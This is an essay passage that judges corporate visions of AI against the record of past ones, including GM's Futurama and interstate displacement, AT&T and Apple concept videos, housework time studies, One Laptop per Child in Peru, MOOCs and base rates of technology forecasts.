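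AI would not give companies a better reason to improve cassava. Farmers grow new cassava from cuttings of the old, so a company that used AI to design a better plant would have trouble earning money from it, as an earlier company would have had with wheat. Seed saved from hybrid maize yields less, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. If seed companies decide how to use AI, they will probably improve maize before cassava. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025), a review of AI and satellite mapping for African farming, also warns that unequal access to these technologies, and control of them by China and the United States, could limit what small farmers gain.

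### What markets did alone

Only the basic mobile phone gives much support to the idea that markets alone can spread a technology among poor people, and even there governments had to open the industry to competition. Markets also brought electricity to most American towns and cities, but most farms got it only after the government began lending to people whom utilities had turned down. The Green Revolution depended on public and charitable money from the start. Mobile internet is somewhere in between, since companies have built networks that cover almost all Africans, but most of the people covered don't yet use them.

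Markets did well where a company could serve one more customer cheaply, collect small payments and keep enough of the money to make a profit. A chatbot meets these conditions for someone who already has a smartphone and affordable data, so Amodei's comparison with phones is fair for that person. For someone without a smartphone, the closer precedent is electricity, when the power line stopped at the edge of town. If AI is used to develop a crop or a medicine for people who can pay very little, the closer precedent is the Green Revolution, and someone other than the customer will have to pay.

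Amodei, Altman and Pachocki don't expect markets to do everything, but they leave out the public lender when they discuss electricity and the public breeders when they discuss better crops. A reader could easily conclude that inventing the technology was the hard part.

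## Whether past corporate visions came true

Electricity, mobile phones and better seeds are selective precedents, because all of them worked. A fairer way to judge how far to trust a corporate vision is to start with old visions and find out what became of them. People who revisit old concept videos usually ask only whether the gadgets now exist. It is just as important to ask whether the company that made the video supplied them, and whether life changed as the video showed, both for people like those in it and for everyone else.

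### Four visions and their results

| Vision | Did the devices arrive? | Did the company supply them? | Did life change for people like those shown? | What about others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1999 A.D.* (1967, set in 1999) | Partly: home computers, online shopping and online banking by the late 1990s, but no kitchen that picks and heats the meals | No. Ford sold Philco in 1974 | Partly. Families could shop from home, but children still went to school all week | About half of American households had no computer in 2000 |
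| *Knowledge Navigator* (1987, set in 2011) | Mostly: tablets in 2010, talking assistants in 2011, agents that converse well from 2022 | Partly: the iPad and Siri, but not the first capable agent | Largely. Professors search, share work and meet online | The share of American academics without tenure or a path to it rose from 47% in 1987 to 68% in 2021 |
| "You Will" (1993–94, no date given) | Nearly all, in some form: electronic tolls in the 1990s, tablets in 2010, but no medical record that works everywhere | Seldom, though AT&T carries much of the data | Partly. Office staff can work anywhere, and often have to | Fewer than a quarter of American workers did any paid work at home in early 2024 |
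| Microsoft's films (1994, set in 2004; 2009, set in about 2014–19; 2011, set in 2021) | Partly: pocket computers and wall-sized touchscreens, but no newspapers on flexible electronic paper | Partly: large screens and translation software, but Microsoft gave up on phones | Office workers have many of the tools but not the calm | About 2.9 billion people had never used the internet in 2021 |

Most of these films promised nothing to the people they left out, so the last column is not a list of broken promises. The technology also did not necessarily cause the outcomes listed there. For example, universities were replacing permanent posts with temporary ones for financial reasons, regardless of what software their professors used.

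Whether the predictions about devices came true depends on how strictly one scores them. AT&T's most famous prediction was that people would send a fax from the beach. They send e-mails and photographs from it instead, which counts as a hit only under generous scoring. KQED looked back at the campaign after 25 years and concluded that almost every promise had come true, though in a slightly different form, since AT&T had imagined video calls from pay phones and concert tickets from cash machines. AT&T also gave no dates, so its predictions could never be shown to have failed. *With Innovation, You Will*, a blog post, counts 14 technologies in the advertisements and says the last became available in 2025, 32 years after the campaign began.

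Apple's film allows a stricter test, because clues in it put the action in September 2011. Dubberly, its creative director, lists ten technologies in the film with the products that delivered them. Two of those products, a university network and a program for mathematical simulations, were already available when Apple made the film. Six of the other eight technologies had arrived by the date depicted, which is a good result, even if Dubberly chose the list himself. The two that came later were the foldable touchscreen, which arrived in 2018, and the bow-tied agent. Apple announced Siri in October 2011, but software that could discuss research as the agent does came more than a decade later.

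Apple made three of the products on that list, more than most companies in the table. Upworthy quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee as saying that most of the companies that eventually made the devices AT&T imagined didn't exist when its advertisements ran. Time notes that today's AT&T, which carries data for those devices, is a different company, descended from Southwestern Bell. Microsoft showed pocket-sized "wallet PCs" in 1994, but people ended up buying such devices from Apple and Android phone makers.

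Companies were worst at predicting what it would be like to live with the devices. In 1993 a KQED reporter, Peter Jon Shuler, interviewed people whom the technology in AT&T's beach advertisement was supposed to liberate. Maureen Glancy, a professor, felt terrorised by the red lights on her new office telephone, because each one meant another message to answer. The forecaster Paul Saffo warned that the "anytime, anyplace office" could become the "every time, everyplace office". Microsoft published some evidence that he was right in 2025, when it reported that the average user of its office software received 117 e-mails and 153 chat messages each working day. Its 2009 film had shown work as effortless.

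### General Motors' model of 1960

General Motors did better than any of these companies with Futurama, its exhibit at the New York World's Fair of 1939–40. Motorways like the ones it depicted now cross the United States, and by the early 1960s GM was selling about half of the country's new cars.

Visitors walked down a dim, blue-lit passage to a moving row of upholstered armchairs, which carried 552 people at a time above a model of America in 1960. *Futurama* (Miller, 2020) gives the fullest account of the ride. It lasted about 16 minutes and covered a third of a mile, and a loudspeaker in each chair described the scene in a friendly, intimate tone. The designer, Norman Bel Geddes, who had worked in the theatre, used chemical vapour for clouds and coloured lights for the time of day. He also used larger model cars as the chairs descended, so that riders felt they were coming in to land.

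The model covered nearly an acre and had half a million buildings and more than a million trees. About 10,000 model cars ran on it, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *FHWA By Day*. Each motorway had seven lanes in each direction, for traffic at 50, 75 and 100 miles an hour, and experts in control towers told drivers by radio when to change lanes. At the end, visitors stepped out into a full-size intersection as imagined for 1960, with pedestrian walkways above the traffic and a showroom of GM's current cars on one corner. They left with a badge that read "I Have Seen the Future". More than five million people had taken the ride by the time the fair closed for the winter.

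GM's model had no churches at first, but after complaints Bel Geddes added 200 places of worship for the 1940 season. It also contained no people. They would have been specks at that scale, so their absence isn't sinister by itself, but GM still made a claim about them when it told visitors that new horizons would lead to "new benefits for everyone, everywhere".

GM spent $7 million on Futurama, about $131 million in 2019 money, and Miller says its narrow aim was to get motorways built. Places Journal's *Highways and Horizons* describes the message as being that the federal government would build the roads and GM would supply the cars. Miller quotes a father in E. L. Doctorow's novel *World's Fair* who works this out on the way home: "we must build them the highways so they can sell us the cars."

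### How much credit Futurama deserves

Federal engineers already had a highway plan when the fair opened. Three days earlier, on April 27, 1939, President Roosevelt had sent Congress a report that recommended a toll-free network of 43,000 kilometres. Weingroff's *Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956*, the government's own history, says that Futurama's "magic motorways" were beyond the technology and budgets of the time but "helped popularize" the idea. Some observers complained that the official plan lacked Futurama's vision. The engineers were "inclined to pooh-pooh" Bel Geddes's scheme, according to a 1939 *Business Week* report.

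The vision's popularity didn't get the roads funded. Congress authorised a national network in 1944 but set aside no special money for it until 1952, and then only $25 million. President Eisenhower, who pushed for the full programme, traced his interest to a miserable army convoy across the country in 1919 and to the motorways he saw in Germany during the war. Congress agreed in 1956 to pay 90% of the cost.

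Miller attributes that law to decades of lobbying by the car industry and its allies. But Weingroff notes that in 1955 truck, oil and tyre companies lobbied against a similar bill, which the House of Representatives rejected by 292 to 123. They wanted roads but objected to the taxes that would pay for them, and changed their position when Congress offered truckers better terms. GM's exhibit therefore deserves some credit for making motorways popular, but very little for the plan or the money. Even its effect on opinion is a guess, since there seem to be no surveys comparing what people thought before and after the ride.

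### The people who lived where the roads went

GM did mention one group who would lose their homes, but only by describing where they lived. In *futurama, autogeddon*, Burgess quotes the narrator of the company's film about the exhibit, who says planners had routed the city motorways to displace run-down business districts and "undesirable slum areas" wherever possible. Turczyn found almost the same sentence in GM's brochure. The company presented this as an improvement and gave no hint of where the residents would go.

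The US Department of Transportation estimates that building the interstates forced out more than 475,000 households between 1957 and 1977 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Those households contained over a million people, according to NBC Washington. These are estimates because nobody kept a full record at the time. Agencies owed tenants no relocation payments, and an accurate count could have exposed the agencies to legal claims, according to *Displacement and Infrastructure Provision* (Valenzuela-Casasempere, 2022).

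That study reconstructs the missing record by mapping the addresses in the 1950 census and overlaying the later motorways. It finds that about 456,000 people in metropolitan areas lived in the path of roads that opened between 1956 and 1970. This is less than half the official figure, but the method could locate only 59% of households. If the others were equally likely to be in the way, the number would be about 780,000, not counting small towns, the countryside and the years after 1970. The two estimates are therefore compatible.

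Some of the confusion about displacement figures comes from their units. *A federal Highways to Boulevards program is the infrastructure project*, by CNU, a group that campaigns to remove urban motorways, cites a 1965 report to Congress that counted 97,185 "families and individuals" displaced in three years, with a family of five counted once.

Anthony Foxx, then Secretary of Transportation, said his department had found that most of the people displaced in the first 20 years were people of colour (Foxx (2016), in *Bridging the Divide*). The Inquirer says more cautiously that most displaced households lived in urban communities with low incomes and high concentrations of people of colour, a description that also covers white families in those communities.

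Valenzuela-Casasempere's data support the general pattern. After adjusting for distance from the city centre, people who lived within two kilometres of a future interstate were about 10 percentage points more likely to be Black than people in the same city who lived seven kilometres away. They also earned less, and their homes were cheaper. Planners' preference for cheap land does not seem to explain the racial disparity, because the federal government's proposed routes also aimed to keep costs down but show no clear racial pattern. The disparity appeared when state officials departed from those proposals. In Miami, they sent Interstate 95 through Overtown, the centre of the city's Black cultural life, and rejected a route along a disused railway.

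GM didn't choose these routes. Many planners already saw motorways as a way to clear slums, and Bel Geddes later proposed a national network that avoided cities. GM's narrator was repeating a common opinion to an audience of millions, most of whom had no reason to think their own homes would be demolished.

Displaced people died about a month earlier on average than neighbours who lived between 100 and 200 metres from the road, and they ended up in worse neighbourhoods. A month is not trivial as an average over hundreds of thousands of people, and the data cover only those who lived to at least 65 and died between 1988 and 2007. The harm would have been cheap to reduce. From the mid-1960s, when most of the urban motorways had already been built, states began to pay displaced families up to $200 towards moving costs. Where they did, the effect on lifespan disappeared. Valenzuela-Casasempere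 estimates that each dollar of these payments produced about $13 in benefits.

Foxx grew up in Charlotte, North Carolina, in a house his grandparents bought in 1961, before two interstates enclosed the neighbourhood. He said the roads carried people "through my neighborhood, but never to my neighborhood". The corner shop disappeared along with the street corner it stood on, and he couldn't get a pizza delivered.

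Interstates also increased trade and economic growth, so the country probably gained a great deal, but they didn't deliver the free-flowing traffic of the model. GM later complained that congestion was worse than ever after four decades and $100 billion, according to Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*, cited by Resilience. Road building still forces people out of their homes, more than 200,000 people over three decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freeways force out residents in communities of color — again*.

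### Housework after the appliances

Cars also added driving to many housewives' work. Grocers, butchers and laundries had once delivered, and doctors had made house calls. When families bought cars, businesses dropped these services, and women drove to the shops and the surgery instead. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan used this example in *More Work for Mother* (1983), where she tested the promise behind kitchens like Karen Shore's, that machines would give women leisure.

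Cowan argued that household technology had mostly saved the labour of other people. A stove that burned less wood spared men and boys some of the chopping, while the woman who cooked on it began to make more elaborate meals. Washing machines replaced laundresses and commercial laundries, so the washing came back into the home, and families started to expect clean clothes every day. Cowan acknowledged that life had improved. By her account, a housewife in 1950 could produce alone the health and cleanliness that had required three or four servants a century earlier, but her own working hours had not fallen.

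The figures available to Cowan supported her. In 1974, Joann Vanek calculated that American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. But this comparison leaves out women who took paid jobs, who were becoming much more common.

In a 2009 study, the economist Valerie Ramey combined time diaries from across the twentieth century. She estimated that women of prime working age spent about six fewer hours a week on housework and childcare in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 fewer by 2005. Most of this reduction came after washing machines and refrigerators were already common. Men's time rose by 13 hours a week over the century. Averaged over the whole population, the hours spent on work at home increased slightly, despite a hundred years of labour-saving machines.

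A study by Suzanne Bianchi and co-authors gives figures close to the year in which Philco-Ford set its film. They exclude childcare and shopping.

| Hours of housework a week, American adults | 1965 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 30.0 | 17.5 |
| Men | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| Women's share of the total | 86% | 64% |

So women did gain time, and the film was too pessimistic about husbands. Appliances were not the only reason. Bianchi and her co-authors attributed about half of the fall in women's hours to changes such as women taking paid work, marrying later and having smaller families. Appliances may have made some of those changes possible, as the economist Jeremy Greenwood and co-authors have argued, in which case they saved time indirectly.

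Other evidence suggests that appliances have only a small direct effect on time spent on housework. When Michael Bittman and co-authors compared Australian households in 1997, women who owned appliances such as dishwashers and dryers spent hardly any less time on housework than women who didn't. Families with more washing-up are more likely to buy a dishwasher, so the comparison may understate how much time the machine saves. Cowan was probably right about full-time housewives up to the 1960s, but wrong if her title is read as a prediction.

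### Laptops and lectures for people left out

Philco-Ford was selling to families who could afford a kitchen. Two later projects, including Facebook's Internet.org, set out to reach people technology companies had neglected.

One Laptop per Child was a non-profit organisation backed by companies including Google and the chipmaker AMD. In 2005 its founder, Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented a laptop that was supposed to cost $100 and reach at least 100 million children within a few years. His vision depicted children as active users who would explore, write programs and teach themselves. The laptop cost nearly twice as much as planned, and the project distributed around three million of them.

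Peru bought almost a third of the laptops, and its government let researchers assign them to rural primary schools at random. Julian Cristia and co-authors compared 319 schools after about 15 months. Schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the others, but their pupils did no better in mathematics or reading. They did slightly better on tests of abstract reasoning and verbal fluency, which gave supporters some hope that the benefits would take longer to appear.

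*Laptops in the Long Run*, by Santiago Cueto and co-authors, followed 531 schools for ten years and found that laptops had no significant effect on test results, finishing school or going to university. There was some evidence that pupils moved up through the grades more slowly. Pupils did become better at using computers, but an earlier gain in reasoning had disappeared.

Hardly any of the schools had internet access, and teachers received a little training but made limited use of the laptops in class. The trial in Peru therefore shows the effect of giving children laptops and little else, not what computers could do in a well-supported school. The lack of support is a weak defense of Negroponte's vision, because he expected children to learn largely without it.

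Online university courses offered the teaching that the laptops lacked. Daphne Koller, who co-founded the online education company Coursera, began a 2012 talk by describing a stampede at the University of Johannesburg, in which a mother died while queuing to get her son one of the last places. She later suggested that the next Einstein might be living in a remote African village. Although this villager was hypothetical, anyone with an internet connection could in fact take courses from leading universities for free.

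In *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente examined what followed, using data on every massive open online course (MOOC) from Harvard and MIT between 2012 and 2018. The courses had 5.6 million learners and 12.7 million registrations. In the final year, about 3% of registrations led to a completed course, lower than in earlier years. Most learners never took another course after their first year, and growth had been almost entirely in the world's most affluent countries. Universities and course companies turned to selling online degrees, mainly to people who already had careers.

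The completion rate makes the courses look worse than they were. Registration was free, and about half of those who registered never opened the course. Among people who paid for a certificate, 46% finished. Even with a 3% completion rate, a course with 50,000 registrations has 1,500 graduates, more than most professors teach in a decade.

The finding about countries is harder to explain away, though it covers only two universities and ends in 2018. Coursera grew rapidly during the pandemic, and by 2021 it had about 14 million registered learners in India, or about 1% of the population. Only the United States had more, with 17 million, or about 5%. Many Indians have clearly found the courses useful, but free access did not lead to equal use in the two countries.

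### How often forecasts come true

In 1967, the year *1999 A.D.* came out, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. They had no products to sell, but when Richard Albright had experts score the list for a 2002 review, fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time.

Accuracy varied widely between fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, including widespread business use of computers and perhaps even pocket telephones. In every other field, fewer than half were right. The failed forecasts included human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light cities at night. Albright attributes the difference to computing power, which got cheaper at a steady rate for decades, so forecasters could extend the trend. Alexander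 Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar difference in 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020, which were more accurate about handling information than about physical effects.

By this standard, the films by Apple and AT&T did about as well as one should expect from informed people writing about computers. But the 80% is a base rate only for whether devices arrived. There seems to be no comparable study of whether technologies changed people's lives as forecasters predicted, or of who benefited.

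### The films nobody replays

Even 80% may be too favorable to companies, because the public mostly remembers the films whose predictions came true. Anderson (2011), in *Future dreams*, noticed that Apple's 1987 video was circulating again soon after the company released Siri. In 1997 the video would have looked like a failure, so nobody had a reason to share it.

At the 1939 New York World's Fair, where GM showed the first Futurama, Chrysler showed a "Rocketport of the Future", in which a crane loaded passengers for London into a giant gun. GM returned to New York in 1964 with a second Futurama, which had an underwater hotel, a base on the Moon and a machine that cut roads through the jungle with lasers. It had the same title and format as the first and drew far more visitors, but its vision did not come true. Writers who want to show that exhibits shape the future nearly always cite the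 1939 Futurama.

Luck alone will produce some impressive films. Suppose 100 companies each make a video with ten predictions, and each prediction has an even chance of coming true, independently of the others. The number of videos with at least nine hits would be about

$$100 \times \frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 1.1$$

and that is the one people will share. If each prediction has an 80% chance, which is Albright's figure for computing, about 38 of the 100 videos will get nine or ten right. A concept video about computers that looks prophetic is therefore weak evidence that its makers saw further than anybody else.

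The table of four visions has this problem too, since it includes some of the best-remembered videos. A fair score would need every film that a set of companies released, including the embarrassing ones, and judges who set their scoring rules before watching.

### What carries over to AI

None of this is a good reason to doubt that AI will become as capable as companies predict. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and people with strong records in prediction how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists put the chance at 8.6%, and the forecasters put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Earlier companies' promises of robot kitchens are the wrong part of the record to use for dismissing AI visions. Albright's results do suggest more caution about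 predictions that depend on things outside the computer, such as factories, clinical trials and clinics.

A chief executive's promise of free versions or low prices binds at most that executive's company. If people end up getting their AI from another company, as most viewers of AT&T's ads did with the gadgets the ads showed, the promise will not apply.

A handful of famous cases isn't enough to estimate how likely AI is to improve ordinary lives, but the cases suggest what to look for. Employers may respond to faster work by expecting more of it, as happened with e-mail. AI could also avoid some of the problems of earlier technologies. A good AI tutor can explain fractions to a child whose teacher is absent, which a laptop couldn't do, and a robot that did all the laundry would save more time than a machine that only made each load easier.

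Governments can find out whether AI tutors work before committing to them. Peru had already distributed hundreds of thousands of laptops when the first results of its trial came out in 2012. A ministry that wants AI tutors could give them to 300 schools, wait two years, test the pupils without the tutors' help, and then decide whether to buy them for the rest of its schools.
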